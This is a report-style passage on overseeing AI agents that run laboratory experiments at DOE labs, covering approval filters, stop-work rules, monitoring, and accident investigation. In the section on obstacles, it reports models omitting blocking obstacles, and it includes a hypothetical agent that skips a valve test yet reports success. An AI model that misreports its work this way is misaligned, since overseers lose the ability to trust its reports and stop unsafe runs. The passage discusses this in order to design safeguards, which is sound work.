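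The agent should not answer these questions itself. Berkeley Lab uses software called Activity Manager to match the level of approval to the hazard. According to the lab's *What is WPC?*, the person leading the work selects its hazards from a library, and the software assigns controls and one of three risk levels. Work at the highest level needs a safety expert's agreement and explicit authorization from the division. If an agent selected the hazards, it would in effect choose how closely people reviewed its work, and leaving out a hazard would lower the risk level. People make this mistake too, as SLAC did when it rated its switchgear job.

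The filter has to add requests together, as with short motor movements at a beamline. If adding more than 100 millilitres of acid needs approval, ten requests for 50 millilitres each should need it too. An agent may split a large addition this way without intending to evade the rule, since adding in small portions is often good chemistry.

The 5% in the example should result from these rules and never be a target. On the first day of a new experiment, perhaps half the requests should go to a person. A manager who adjusts the filter until it sends only 15 requests a day is basing the amount of review on staff availability instead of danger.

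Spot checks can reveal a filter that often approves requests wrongly, but not one that does so only occasionally. Suppose someone examines three randomly chosen automatic approvals a day and finds nothing wrong in 100 days. Those 300 clean results would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of automatic approvals are mistakes. At 285 automatic approvals a day, that could still mean nearly three mistakes daily. Sending the filter requests known to be dangerous would measure its misses more directly, provided that a later block kept those requests from reaching the equipment.

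#### When nobody is there to approve

Even a 15-minute review can delay an experiment for hours if the agent requests it at three in the morning. QuEra's agent often waited for confirmation before actions it judged slightly risky, which left some experiments paused all night, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, an account of the tests by the technology company noze. QuEra's team said it preferred an overly cautious agent to one that was not cautious enough.

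Better timing could avoid many of these pauses. In the afternoon, software can compare a planned run with the permit and list every step that will need a person's approval, so that someone can approve or remove those steps before going home. The agent can work on other approved tasks while it waits for any remaining approvals. It should also get any approval it needs before starting a step that it cannot safely leave half finished. For example, a warm reaction that needs a second ingredient may not be safe to leave until morning, unlike a laser whose frequency is slightly wrong.

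The Toronto campaign needed very little human time. The researcher enabled the agent, approved its limits and raised the budget, all within the first 52 minutes. That was enough for an agent that only measured finished reactions. An agent that also mixed the reactions would need more decisions from people, who should spend more than a minute on some of them.

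## Stop-work authority when an AI agent runs the experiment

A manager who authorizes an experiment cannot foresee everything that might go wrong, so DOE's worker safety rule lets the people doing the work stop it. When an AI agent runs the experiment, those people may be asleep, in another building, or unsure what the agent will do next.

### Who may stop work, and who may restart it

Section 851.20 of the rule, which appears in FindLaw's *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*, gives workers two rights of this kind. They may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious harm and that there is too little time to use the normal reporting channels. They may also stop work when they discover that employees face imminent danger or another serious hazard. Both rights apply only to danger to people, so the risk of ruining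 a sample would not qualify.

Workers must use the right to stop work "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the procedures in their employer's safety programme. Managers have to write those procedures and let workers report hazards without reprisal, according to the Department of Energy.

Laboratories can extend stop-work authority beyond what the law requires. Battelle's *The Safe Conduct of Research*, a booklet from a non-profit that helps run several DOE laboratories, states that anyone can stop work and is expected to do so whenever they are uncertain about safety. That includes visiting researchers, who may not count as "workers" under DOE's rule because they are not a contractor's employees. An AI agent is not an employee either, so it has no stop-work right unless a laboratory gives it similar authority.

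DOE can also stop a laboratory's work. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, allow the Secretary of Energy to mandate a stoppage through a compliance order. Under the safety clause in the laboratories' contracts, a DOE contracting officer can stop work that creates an imminent danger and decides when it may resume.

When a worker stops work, the rule lets the contractor decide most of the details of restarting. It is more specific for construction, where it requires work in the affected area to stop until protective measures are in place if the contractor cannot immediately correct a newly discovered hazard (Code of Federal Regulations (2012)).

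One of Battelle's case studies shows the danger of restarting equipment without knowing why it stopped. A researcher found that a device would not enter standby because a breaker had tripped, and reset the breaker. When the device still did not respond, the researcher opened it, found a second tripped breaker, on a 480-volt supply, and reset that too. An arc flash followed behind a nearby panel. The researcher's only injury was temporary ringing in the ears. The laboratory trained staff to reset a breaker only if the cause of the trip was obvious, and otherwise to call an electrician.

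Whether a tripped breaker or a person stopped the experiment, someone should know before restarting it what caused the stop, what condition the materials and equipment are in, and whether the hazard analysis is still valid.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

The Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (January 2026) proposes amendments to the worker safety rule. It would not change section 851.20, but it could still affect stop-work procedures at Idaho National Laboratory and other sites under the Office of Nuclear Energy. At these sites, contractors would no longer need the department's approval for their safety programmes, which contain the stop-work procedures, and the construction requirement would become guidance.

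DOE argues that contractors could then fit their programmes to their own hazards and move money from paperwork to training. A contractor might well use that freedom to write a better stop-work procedure. If it wrote a worse one, DOE would have to find the problem through ordinary oversight, after the procedure was in use.

A variance package from the Department of Energy (2026), dated 5 January, adopts the same terms for these contractors until the amended rule takes effect. DOE reopened the comment period until 23 March at a labour group's request, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Testing Safety Rules Get Extra Comment Time from DOE*. In late July, eCFR's *Worker Safety and Health Program* did not yet include the new section.

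Protection against reprisal may also change. The DOE rule that protects contractors' employees who report dangers or refuse dangerous work, 10 CFR Part 708, will expire on 13 July 2027 unless DOE extends it, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years*. Other federal whistleblower laws would still apply. Part 708 is one of more than 20 rules to which DOE has added expiry dates. *DOE moves to sunset 'outdated' regulations* (Marshall, 2026) reports critics' complaints that DOE bypassed public comment.

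### Why people keep working

People can see the disruption a stop causes but not the accident it prevents. Battelle therefore advises laboratories to acknowledge openly when a job is under time pressure and to pay more attention to safety while the pressure lasts.

In 2011, a laboratory technician needed to heat something under argon, but the usual oven was out for repair. The technician ran a metal gas line under the door of another furnace. The line kept the door from closing far enough to press the power switch, so the technician wedged a small block against the switch. Days later, a junior technician did the job the same way and received a mild shock when the line touched a live heating element. Without the block, opening the door would have turned the element off.

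The junior technician had followed a senior colleague's instructions without questioning them. Battelle warns that students and junior staff tend to see uncertainty as a sign of professional weakness. They may find it just as hard to question an agent that is better at chemistry than they are and has made no mistakes all week.

People also get used to warning signs, as the workers at Los Alamos may have done with foaming and smoke. At another laboratory, researchers tested a vessel of molten salt for two years with its top open to watch steam bubble through it. Nobody had analysed the hazards of leaving it open. The equipment then sat idle for two years for lack of money. When testing resumed in 2013, pressure built up and threw steam and molten salt out of the top, injuring a researcher's head, chest, arm and shoulder. The earlier tests may have made the open vessel seem safe.

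Fear of reprisal is another reason to keep quiet. On 29 October 2026, a National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) judge ruled that United Cleanup Oak Ridge (UCOR) had unlawfully disciplined, transferred, suspended and fired employees who challenged management, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOE Celebrated Its Nuclear Cleanup Contractor's Safety Record* (2026). The NLRB is the federal agency that protects employees who act together over working conditions. UCOR demolishes old nuclear buildings for DOE in Tennessee and does not run Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

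One of them operated equipment at a landfill. At a meeting with UCOR's chief executive in October 2022, the operator complained that no water truck was available to keep down the dust. The operator promised to keep working safely, but not to keep filling in voluntary safety cards if managers left the problems unsolved. Two days later, UCOR issued the operator a last-chance warning for refusing to follow safety protocols. It was the operator's first disciplinary action, and nobody had interviewed them beforehand.

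The ruling concerns complaints, not a stop-work call, and it did not find that UCOR had broken nuclear safety rules. It may not be final. NLRB's *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC*, the docket for one of the complaints, shows that the case went to the full Board the same day and is still open. But an employee considering a stop-work call could reasonably notice that a ruling took four years.

Reprisal can also follow an actual stop. A railway worker in Arkansas called a safety stand-down because of nearby lightning and refused to work until the storm passed. Union Pacific removed the worker from service within minutes and later fired them. *OSHA Orders Railroad to Reinstate Fired Worker* (gHale, 2026) reports that, more than two years after the dismissal, the federal workplace safety agency ordered the railway to reinstate the worker. These cases show that reprisal happens, but not how common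 it is at the national laboratories.

### When "everything off" is dangerous

Workers usually stop a job by putting down their tools and stepping back. Some experiments can't be stopped that way because they need equipment to keep running in their safe state, the condition in which someone can leave them without harm.

Suppose that a pump drips a reagent into a stirred flask at 40 °C, and a cooling jacket removes the heat of the reaction. In this example with invented numbers, the flask holds 1 kilogram of liquid that takes 2 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C. Some of the reagent has not reacted yet, and it will release 100 kilojoules when it does. Without cooling, the temperature would rise by

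100 kJ ÷ (1 kg × 2 kJ per kg per °C) = 50 °C

Cutting all the power would stop both the pump and the cooling. The mixture could then heat up towards 90 °C, and if the solvent is ethanol, it would boil at 78 °C. Stopping only the pump would let the remaining reagent react while the cooling jacket carried the heat away.

If the stirrer fails, restarting it is also hazardous. The reagent may settle into a separate layer and stop reacting, so the flask looks calm. When someone switches the stirrer back on, the layers mix and all of the settled reagent can react at once.

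A laboratory therefore needs at least three ways to stop an experiment. A **hold** starts no new steps but keeps the present conditions under control. A **controlled shutdown** follows a planned sequence until the experiment can be left alone. An **emergency stop** immediately cuts off whatever is about to hurt someone. For the flask, they would work like this:

| | Pump | Cooling and stirring | When to use it |
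|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Pauses | Stay on | A reading is missing or looks odd |
| Controlled shutdown | Off | Stay on until the reagent has reacted, then off | The hold has lasted too long, or the cooling is getting weaker |
| Emergency stop | Off at once | Stay on, with backup power if necessary | A robot arm is about to hit someone |

In the last row, the emergency stop also cuts power to the robot arm. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for electrical equipment on machines, similarly distinguishes between cutting power at once, stopping the machine before cutting power, and stopping it with the power left on. But the standard covers machinery, so someone still has to work out how to handle the chemicals when the experiment stops.

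The safe state can change from one step to the next. Switching everything off is safe before the pump starts, unsafe halfway through, and possibly safe again once the reagent has reacted. The hazard analysis should name the safe state for every step, so that neither an agent nor a student has to work it out during an emergency.

A hold also needs a time limit, because solvent evaporates and cooling can fail. A separate controller should start the hold if it loses contact with the agent, and begin a controlled shutdown when the time limit expires. Otherwise, a crashed program could leave the pump running at its last setting.

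### Who or what calls the stop

A person might stop the agent, the agent might stop itself, or the agent might try to stop people's work. The table gives one possible set of rules for these cases, inferred from DOE's practice. Nobody appears to have tested the rules in a laboratory.

| Stop | Signal | Who can override it | Who restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person stops the agent | Any concern about safety | Nobody until someone has resolved the concern | The manager named in the permit, after talking to the person who called the stop |
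| The agent stops itself | A limit reached, a reading missing or unexpected, or a step with no confirmed result | The named manager or deputy, never another agent | The same manager; the agent itself only after routine waits, such as a full queue |
| The agent stops other people's work | A measurement that those people agreed on in advance | The person in charge of that work, after checking on the spot and recording why | The manager of that work |

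#### A person stops the agent

A person should be able to stop the experiment without having to understand the agent's plan or persuade the agent. A convincing explanation from the agent is useful to investigators, but it should not lift the stop.

The control also has to stop the equipment itself. The approved script at the Advanced Light Source could move magnets about once every six seconds. Closing the chat window might stop the language model but leave such a script running. If someone took half a minute to find the right command, the magnets could move about five more times. A laboratory can avoid this by connecting a physical button to the equipment's own controller, so that it works without a password and blocks commands from every program.

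#### The agent stops itself

An agent can compare every reading with its expected value, and it cannot lose its job for reporting a problem. In these respects, it could be better at stopping an experiment than a tired researcher.

Agents often retry a failed step, as the Genentech agent did with its bubbles. This resembles resetting a breaker without knowing why it tripped. A retry is usually harmless if the step only reads a sensor, but if the step adds material, heat or pressure, the agent should go into a hold instead.

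Some of these holds will be needless, and a manager may override them after inspecting the equipment. If the same needless hold recurs, the laboratory should revise the trigger through change control before staff get used to dismissing it without checking.

#### The agent stops other people's work

A laboratory could require people to pause when an agent raises an alarm. Even without such a rule, any worker who hears the alarm has a reason to use their own stop-work authority.

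Letting the agent shut down other people's equipment is riskier, because it may know little about how they are using it. If it detected a leak and closed a shared water valve, it could cut off the cooling to a reaction in the next hood. By default, an agent should stop its own equipment, sound the alarm and let other people decide whether to stop theirs. Everyone who uses the equipment must agree to any exception, such as letting the agent close a gas supply when a detector finds a leak.

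### What a camera system can detect

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system at the University of Liverpool that already works roughly this way, built for a chemistry laboratory with three mobile robots. Ordinary cameras with depth sensors monitor the people, and infrared cameras monitor places where a fire might start, such as a hotplate. The system uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to assess what the people are doing.

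If someone is not wearing a lab coat, the system freezes the robots and plays a spoken warning. If the person is still not wearing one ten minutes later, it messages staff. If someone appears to have collapsed, it alerts colleagues and tries to move the robots out of the way of anyone coming to help. If an infrared camera measures a temperature above a set limit (55 °C in the tests), the system tries to move the robots away from the possible fire and alerts staff.

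Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested two small models on recordings from the laboratory and simulated the robots' responses. The wording of the questions made a large difference. When asked only whether the person was wearing a lab coat, the better model was right 74% of the time. Combining three questions raised this to 97.5%. The researchers also staged possible accidents by kneeling or crawling. When asked only whether the person was prone, the models were right 78% of the time at best, compared with 97% for a combination of questions.

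A system that is 97% accurate can still raise many false alarms. If it checked one image a minute for eight hours a day and got about 3% of them wrong, it would raise about 14 false alarms on a day when nobody collapsed. Requiring two alarms in a row would remove some of these, but not those caused by someone kneeling for several minutes to clean out a low cupboard.

The models were much worse at deciding where the robots should go. With only a map of the laboratory, they succeeded in two to six of every ten trials and sometimes sent robots towards the fire. The larger model succeeded in nine or ten of every ten trials when it could choose only from a list from which other software had removed every position too close to the danger, so much of the safety came from the list rather than the model.

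Ten trials are also too few to show that a safety system is reliable. Even ten successes in ten would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that these models cannot yet be trusted to make safety decisions by themselves, but are promising for alerting people. Newer models would probably do better on both tasks.

No camera could have detected the pressure in the Oak Ridge vial or the neutrons at Sandia. An infrared camera set to alarm at 55 °C might have given little warning about the Los Alamos drum, because a drum in a slow runaway reaction can stay well below that temperature until near the end. An alarm triggered by steady warming at any temperature would have gone off much sooner.

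### Overnight runs with a student on call

An alert helps only if someone can respond in time. At the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Berkeley Lab run, robots mix and bake powders through the night, and an AI agent proposes the next experiments. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that work halts if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. If the robots cannot recover, a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

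Halting seems suitable for much of this work, because a tray of powder can usually sit until morning, but the flask with the cooling jacket would need immediate action if its cooling failed. An experiment should run unattended only if it can stay safely paused for longer than the person on call takes to respond, or if it can shut down without help.

A second person on call would make a missed alert less likely. But if the messaging service is down, neither person gets the alert, so the controlled shutdown cannot depend on either of them responding.

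The camera view may be enough to restart after a jam, because the student can see that the rack is free. It is weaker evidence after a spill, since it may not show what spilled or whether powder got into a motor. If the material is hazardous, somebody should go and look.

The A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson. At that rate, an error that goes unnoticed for eight hours could affect as much work as one person does in 20 weeks.

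In the laboratory's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it. Nothing suggests that the button was a safety device, but a start button that only a person can press means someone is standing next to the machine when it starts. A laboratory that automates such a button should ask whether anyone was relying on that person being there.

### Obstacles that the agent does not mention

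The A-Lab's student can respond to a jam only because the system reports it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two models that scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

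These tests took place outside a laboratory, and a missing file harms nobody, but the same omission in an experiment could defeat a stop rule. Suppose an agent must confirm that a relief valve works before heating a vessel, and stop if the valve fails its test. The test program will not open, so the agent skips the test, heats the vessel and reports that the heating is complete. The stop rule never applies because no failed test is on record, and a manager reading the report would see a successful run.

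For a stop to work, something has to detect the problem, report it and lead someone or something to act. If, to use invented figures, these happen 95%, 80% and 95% of the time, the experiment stops in

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 72%

of the cases in which it should. Better sensors that detected 99% of problems would raise this only to about 75%. Reporting 99% of the problems would raise it to 89%.

Instructions to report every obstacle are worth including because they helped in Codex, but they depend on the model following them. A stronger arrangement does not rely on the agent to report problems. The heater's controller could stay locked until it received a passing result directly from the valve test, and treat a missing result as a failure. Software could also copy every error and refused command into a log that the agent cannot edit, and compare that log with the agent's report.

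### When a stop is worth its cost

Stopping costs time and materials, so a laboratory needs some way to decide how weak a warning should be enough. A simple rule is to stop when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of harm if the work continues, L is the loss that stopping would avoid, and C is the cost of a needless stop. If a needless stop costs $2,000 and the accident would cost $5 million, the threshold is

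p > 2,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.0004

or 1 chance in 2,500.

At that threshold, 2,499 of every 2,500 stops will prove needless, and all 2,500 together will cost as much as the one accident they prevent. A manager who judges workers by how often their stops prove necessary will therefore teach them to stop far too late. DOE first estimated that reopening WIPP would cost $242 million. If that figure is taken as the loss, a $2,000 pause to check an absorbent would have been worthwhile if the chance of an accident was at least about 1 in 121,000.

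When a stop costs less, a weaker warning is enough to justify it. If a hold costs only $50, the probability of a $5 million accident that justifies stopping falls to 1 in 100,000. This is a good reason to design experiments that can pause and resume without ruining the sample. The type of stop also matters, because cutting power to the cooled flask could cause the loss the stop was meant to prevent.

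A laboratory can use the rule to add stops but should never use it to refuse one. Nobody can put a satisfactory value on an injury, and a worker's legal right to stop work depends on a reasonable belief about danger, not on a calculation.

If the agent estimated p continuously and stopped when the estimate passed the threshold, its estimates would be too small to check easily. A laboratory would need about 7,500 comparable runs without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 0.0004.

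The mistake that creates the danger can also make the agent underestimate it. An agent that confuses wheat litter with clay would calculate a very low chance of a fire. If it used 0.0001 for p when the true value was 0.01, it would put the expected cost of continuing at $500, which is less than the cost of stopping. The true expected cost would be $50,000. Overlooking an obstacle or leaving it out would distort the estimate in the same way.

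The agent's estimate should therefore be one of several triggers for stopping work. A sensor reading beyond its limit, a missing reading or a person pressing the stop button should each be enough to stop the work, even if the agent's estimate is low. More triggers mean more needless stops. If there are four, and each independently gives a false alarm once in 100 runs, about 4% of runs will stop needlessly, at a cost of about $80 per run averaged over all runs. That cost is worth paying if the triggers together prevent at least one $5 million accident in every 62,500 runs.

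## Repeated accidents, and how to investigate one that involves an agent

DOE investigates accidents to keep them from happening again, but similar ones still occur. On 15 June 2026, a fire broke out in a glovebox at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. It was the fourth glovebox fire there since January 2023 that safety inspectors considered preventable. Nothing suggests that an AI agent played a part in any of them. But in the latest fire, a furnace was following a program with nobody in the room, as would often happen in an experiment run by an agent.

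### Four fires in three and a half years

A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with long gloves built into its walls, so that people can handle plutonium without inhaling it. A fire that burns through a glove or breaks a window can let plutonium into the room.

In June, workers were testing how to heat-treat a resin used to recover americium, using a batch that contained no nuclear material. They programmed the furnace and left under a permit for unattended operations. When they came back, they noticed an odd smell, then smoke and flames, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). They shut down the furnace and set off the alarm, and the fire went out by itself. Nobody was hurt, and no contamination spread. If the furnace followed its program, it should have stayed well below the resin's self-ignition temperature. Six weeks later, nobody had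 released an explanation, according to Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026).

The earlier fires started in other ways. On 9 January 2023, a used grinding disk ignited while a worker was moving it between gloveboxes. The disk had been in contact with plutonium, and fine plutonium particles can catch fire in air. Staff found no process change that would explain the fire, and nobody told the fire department, according to *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending January 13, 2023* (Boussouf and Gutowski, 2023).

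On 6 November 2023, workers switched on a crusher to pulverize material left over from 1983. The material flashed and burned, and every air monitor in the room went off. The likely cause was calcium metal in the old material (Gutowski, *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending November 10, 2023*, 2023). On 20 March 2025, a saw blade caught fire in a glovebox, apparently because workers were cooling it with ethanol. Managers had approved the ethanol to keep the samples free of chemical contamination (DNFSB, *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending March 28, 2025*, 2025).

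After the June fire, DNFSB inspectors looked at all four together. In each case, no fire protection specialist had adequately evaluated the activity. In three of them, probably all but the one involving the grinding disk, the laboratory had changed the work in a way that added a fire hazard and had not evaluated the change.

This is the judgement of inspectors stationed at the site, not a formal finding by DNFSB's board members. The four accidents also had different direct causes, involving plutonium dust, calcium, ethanol and resin. But a laboratory that corrects only direct causes will ban ethanol on saws and still have no review when someone puts a new resin in a furnace.

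### Evaluations in place of automatic suppression

Most gloveboxes in the facility have no automatic fire suppression, although DOE standards and fire codes call for it. Around 2017, managers approved an alternative in which the laboratory would use detailed fire hazard evaluations to justify other measures that gave equivalent protection, and would build those measures into the gloveboxes and the work.

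Ordinary sprinklers would add a hazard, because water slows neutrons and can allow a smaller amount of plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. In early 2024, the laboratory was planning how to keep fires inside certain gloveboxes from setting off the building's sprinklers, because water might then enter a damaged box. Many gloveboxes had no analysis of what would happen if they flooded, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024). Using gas to put out fires would avoid the water, but engineers would have to check that the extra pressure did not push contamination out of the box.

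Relying on evaluations instead of a suppression system is reasonable only while the evaluations match the work. A suppression system can act on burning ethanol or resin even if nobody expected either to be there, but an evaluation offers much less protection against a fuel brought in after the specialist wrote the evaluation.

The laboratory had warnings before June. In March 2026, DOE's field office refused to accept a recent glovebox fire evaluation, partly because the evaluation did not adequately identify and analyse hazards. In the same week, managers noted that control of combustible materials, which had been improving since early 2025, was getting worse again, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 20, 2026* (2026).

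### Corrections that covered one task

Los Alamos responded to earlier events, but its corrections were often narrow. On the day the grinding disk ignited, other workers saw sparks as they poured an old plutonium powder into a tray. Boussouf and Gutowski note that after an event in 2021, the laboratory had written procedures for moving materials from gloveboxes filled with inert gas to ones filled with air. After the sparks, staff began checking which similar materials awaiting disposal needed extra controls. Ten months later, the 1983 material flashed in the crusher. Workers were preparing it for processing, not disposal, so the review might not have included it.

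The facility's safety basis had a similar gap. It covered sudden fires in other processes and gloveboxes but not during crushing (Gutowski, 2023, *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending December 1, 2023*).

The same report describes a milder version of the mistake made in 2014, when a revised procedure lost the specialists' recommendation. At Area G, the waste storage site at Los Alamos, a revision had removed a required plan for heavy lifts. Workers completed several operations without the plan before managers noticed and stopped the work. No one was hurt, and managers began asking whether their way of writing procedures was adequate.

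Old waste remains a problem at Los Alamos. Scripps News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab pose* (4 December 2026) reported that the state was moving to revoke WIPP's permit because federal officials had not dealt with deteriorating drums at the lab.

Agents could help with the problem of narrow corrections by searching past accidents by hazard, whereas people tend to look for accidents involving the same task. An agent planning the crushing job could have found the report on the sparking powder, because both jobs exposed old, poorly understood material to air. This would work only if someone had written the report and the agent had access to it.

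### Project Velocity and the reporting rules

The Department of Energy (DOE) changed many of its rules on operations and reporting in August 2026, in a programme first called Project Velocity. DOE says the old requirements were outdated and duplicative, and that Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the National Academies had criticized their complexity for more than three decades. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), DOE promises scientists more time for research while keeping strong protections for workers and the public.

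On 20 November, two Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, asked DOE's acting inspector general to evaluate the programme. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), argues that the changes weaken safety protections and "eliminate standardized occurrence and injury reporting". They want to know

- who influenced the changes, and whether contractors drafted any of the wording,
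- what safety analysis DOE did, and whether saving money was the main motive,
- whether DOE can still oversee its contractors independently, and
- whether it can still detect worker exposures and other risks early.

They asked for a briefing on the inspector general's plans within 30 days.

The two sides also give different counts of the directives, and neither explains the difference. Murray and Kaptur refer to 46 revised directives and 4 cancelled ones, 50 in all. Berkeley Lab puts the first phase at approximately 58, of which 34 are in its own contract.

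The new texts partly support both sides. The Department of Energy's revised order on conduct of operations keeps detailed requirements for logs, equipment status and resetting protective devices. None of its 14 elements covers investigating abnormal events or writing technical procedures, although laboratories may have those duties under other rules. The revised order on operating experience still requires sites to share lessons, and the department still lists occurrence reports among the information that headquarters should analyse. If sites file fewer of these reports, or each site uses its own format, headquarters will have less usable information.

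A common reporting format matters most for rare events. Suppose each of the 17 laboratories has one near miss a year in which a robot adds a chemical twice. No single laboratory would see a trend, but 17 matching reports would be hard to overlook. DOE could cut much of the duplication in reporting and still keep one short, standard report. It is too early to tell whether reporting has fallen.

Outside scrutiny has also become harder. DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July that DOE had explicitly denied eight of its requests for access over six months and had not shared many draft safety directives and regulations with it. One denial concerned a regular call on which nuclear weapons sites share safety lessons. Officials replied that the call was only for their own staff and contractors, and sent DNFSB the written presentations.

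That month, DNFSB stopped posting its weekly inspection reports while it worked with DOE on a review of sensitive information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Much of the public account of the glovebox fires comes from those reports. In October, ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) cited a staff report from September, so the suspension may have ended or eased.

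### Which events deserve an investigation

At the Office of Nuclear Energy, the radiation dose that can trigger an accident investigation board has doubled from two to four times the legal limit, which for the whole body means from 10 rem to 20. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that DOE rewrote the order behind this change, along with others, to speed up experimental reactors, and shared them with ten companies before the public knew of them. NPR counted 750 pages cut, about two-thirds of the original. DOE says the new rules maintain safety, but Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, fears that DOE is cutting the procedures that would normally test whether a reactor is safe.

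The case for a higher threshold is that a board takes at least four federal employees away from their normal duties, and that a contractor can investigate many accidents competently. But harmless events can also be worth investigating, and the Department of Energy's order partly recognizes this by requiring whoever decides on a board to also consider the value of the knowledge to be gained. That requirement would favour appointing a board for the first serious accident involving an agent.

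Some informative events do not reach DOE's reporting system. In March 2026, a miscommunication at the Los Alamos tritium facility left two valves in the wrong position during a transfer of helium. The pressure burst a rupture disk, a thin plate designed to fail first, and the gas went safely into a tank. Managers concluded that they did not have to report the event to DOE. DNFSB notes that a similar incident happened with tritium about four years earlier.

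A blocked command from an agent would probably go unreported in the same way. Investigating every refusal would be excessive, because many, like those at Toronto, have routine causes such as a full queue. As a proposal, a laboratory could investigate when the last remaining safeguard kept an agent's command from injuring someone, when an agent's report omits a failed safety test, or when a dangerous request refused at one site turns up at another. The contractor could handle most of these cases itself with the voluntary review that DOE's handbook describes for near misses.

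### Evidence to preserve

The order requires contractors to help preserve evidence and document the accident scene. When an accident involves an agent, the scene also includes files and computer memory, some of which may change within minutes. The table is a proposed list, because DOE's documents do not yet cover agents.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the same model would do it again | The developer updates or retires the model |
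| Prompts, including notes and files the agent loaded | What information the agent had | The agent overwrites its notes in the next session |
| Tool calls, with every reply and refusal | What the agent requested and what came back | The log keeps only successful commands |
| Sensor and controller records | What the equipment did | Someone cuts the power or new data replace the old |
| Permit, limits and hazard analysis | What the agent had permission to do | Someone corrects the settings after the accident |
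| Physical remains | What was really in the vessel | Someone cleans up |

People's safety comes first, so staff should put the equipment in its safe state even if that destroys evidence. Next, they should block the agent's commands and copy its session before anyone asks it a question, because each question adds to the record it works from. An audit log like the one at the Advanced Light Source beamline would supply part of the evidence, but investigators would still need a sample of the residue.

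Investigators also have to compare the robot's clock with the agent's. If the robot's clock is 90 seconds behind, its log may show a heater starting before the agent sent the command. Unless investigators correct for the difference, they could spend days looking for a second program that doesn't exist.

The Office of Nuclear Energy's order requires investigation files to be kept for 75 years, but a commercial model may be available for only a few years. A laboratory that uses one should therefore run any tests on the version involved in the accident soon afterward, or arrange for the developer to keep a copy.

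### An oven fire, step by step

In this invented case, an agent directs a robot that rinses 40 porous ceramic parts in water and dries them in a 50-litre oven at 120 °C. The water leaves spots, so on Tuesday evening the agent switches to ethanol, which the robot carries for another project. The robot loads the wet parts into the oven, and a few minutes later, while nobody is in the room, the vapour ignites and blows the door open.

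The parts hold about 0.2 millilitres of ethanol each, or 8 millilitres in total. Evaporating about 3 millilitres is enough to make the air in an oven of this size flammable. The oven stayed at 120 °C, far below the roughly 360 °C at which ethanol ignites on its own, but the surface of its heating element was much hotter. The direct cause was ethanol vapour touching that surface.

The investigators begin with barrier analysis.

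| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Permit | It allowed only water, but the software checked a list of everything approved for the robot, which included ethanol |
| Evening review | A technician approved a summary that said "improved rinse" |
| Oven temperature limit | It worked, but it limited the air temperature, not the temperature of the element |
| Ventilation | The oven had none, because the laboratory had bought it to dry off water |
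| Door latch | It released under pressure, as designed, and probably kept the oven from bursting |

For the change analysis, they compare Tuesday's run with Monday's, which went well. They find three differences: the ethanol, a new version of the model installed on Tuesday morning, and the loading of the oven, which a technician did by hand on Monday and the robot did on Tuesday. A technician would probably have smelled the ethanol, much as the workers at Los Alamos noticed an odd smell before they saw smoke. The lab had not listed the technician's sense of smell as a barrier, so nobody considered what would replace it.

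The new model version looks suspicious. To test it, the investigators give each version the saved prompts and files 20 times, with a simulated robot. One replay would not be enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The old version chooses ethanol in 6 of its 20 replays and the new one in 9, a difference that could easily be chance. If the old version had a 30% chance of choosing ethanol each night, the chance that it would do so at least once in ten nights is

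1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Going back to the old version would therefore only have delayed the fire. The investigators then correct the permit check and repeat the replays. The agent still requests ethanol in some of them, but the software blocks the request every time.

They also ask why the check used the wrong list. An engineer wrote the check when the robot had only one project, so the robot's list and the task's list were identical. When a second project brought ethanol, nobody reviewed the check. The root cause is that the laboratory had no change control requiring a review of its safety software when the robot's use changed. The board's judgment of need would be for the laboratory to create that review and to enforce each task's own permit. DNFSB's inspectors found a similar problem at Los Alamos, where the fire evaluations had not been updated when the work changed.

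### Why "the model erred" is not a root cause

Saying that the model chose a flammable solvent may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the choice was possible or why nothing stopped it. The same would be true if a worker had chosen the solvent. *Causal Analysis* (Hobbs, 2024), a presentation by one of the people who revised DOE's causal analysis standard, treats human error as the starting point of an investigation. Investigators should find out why an action made sense to the person at the time, and then which parts of the system prompted the error or failed to catch it.

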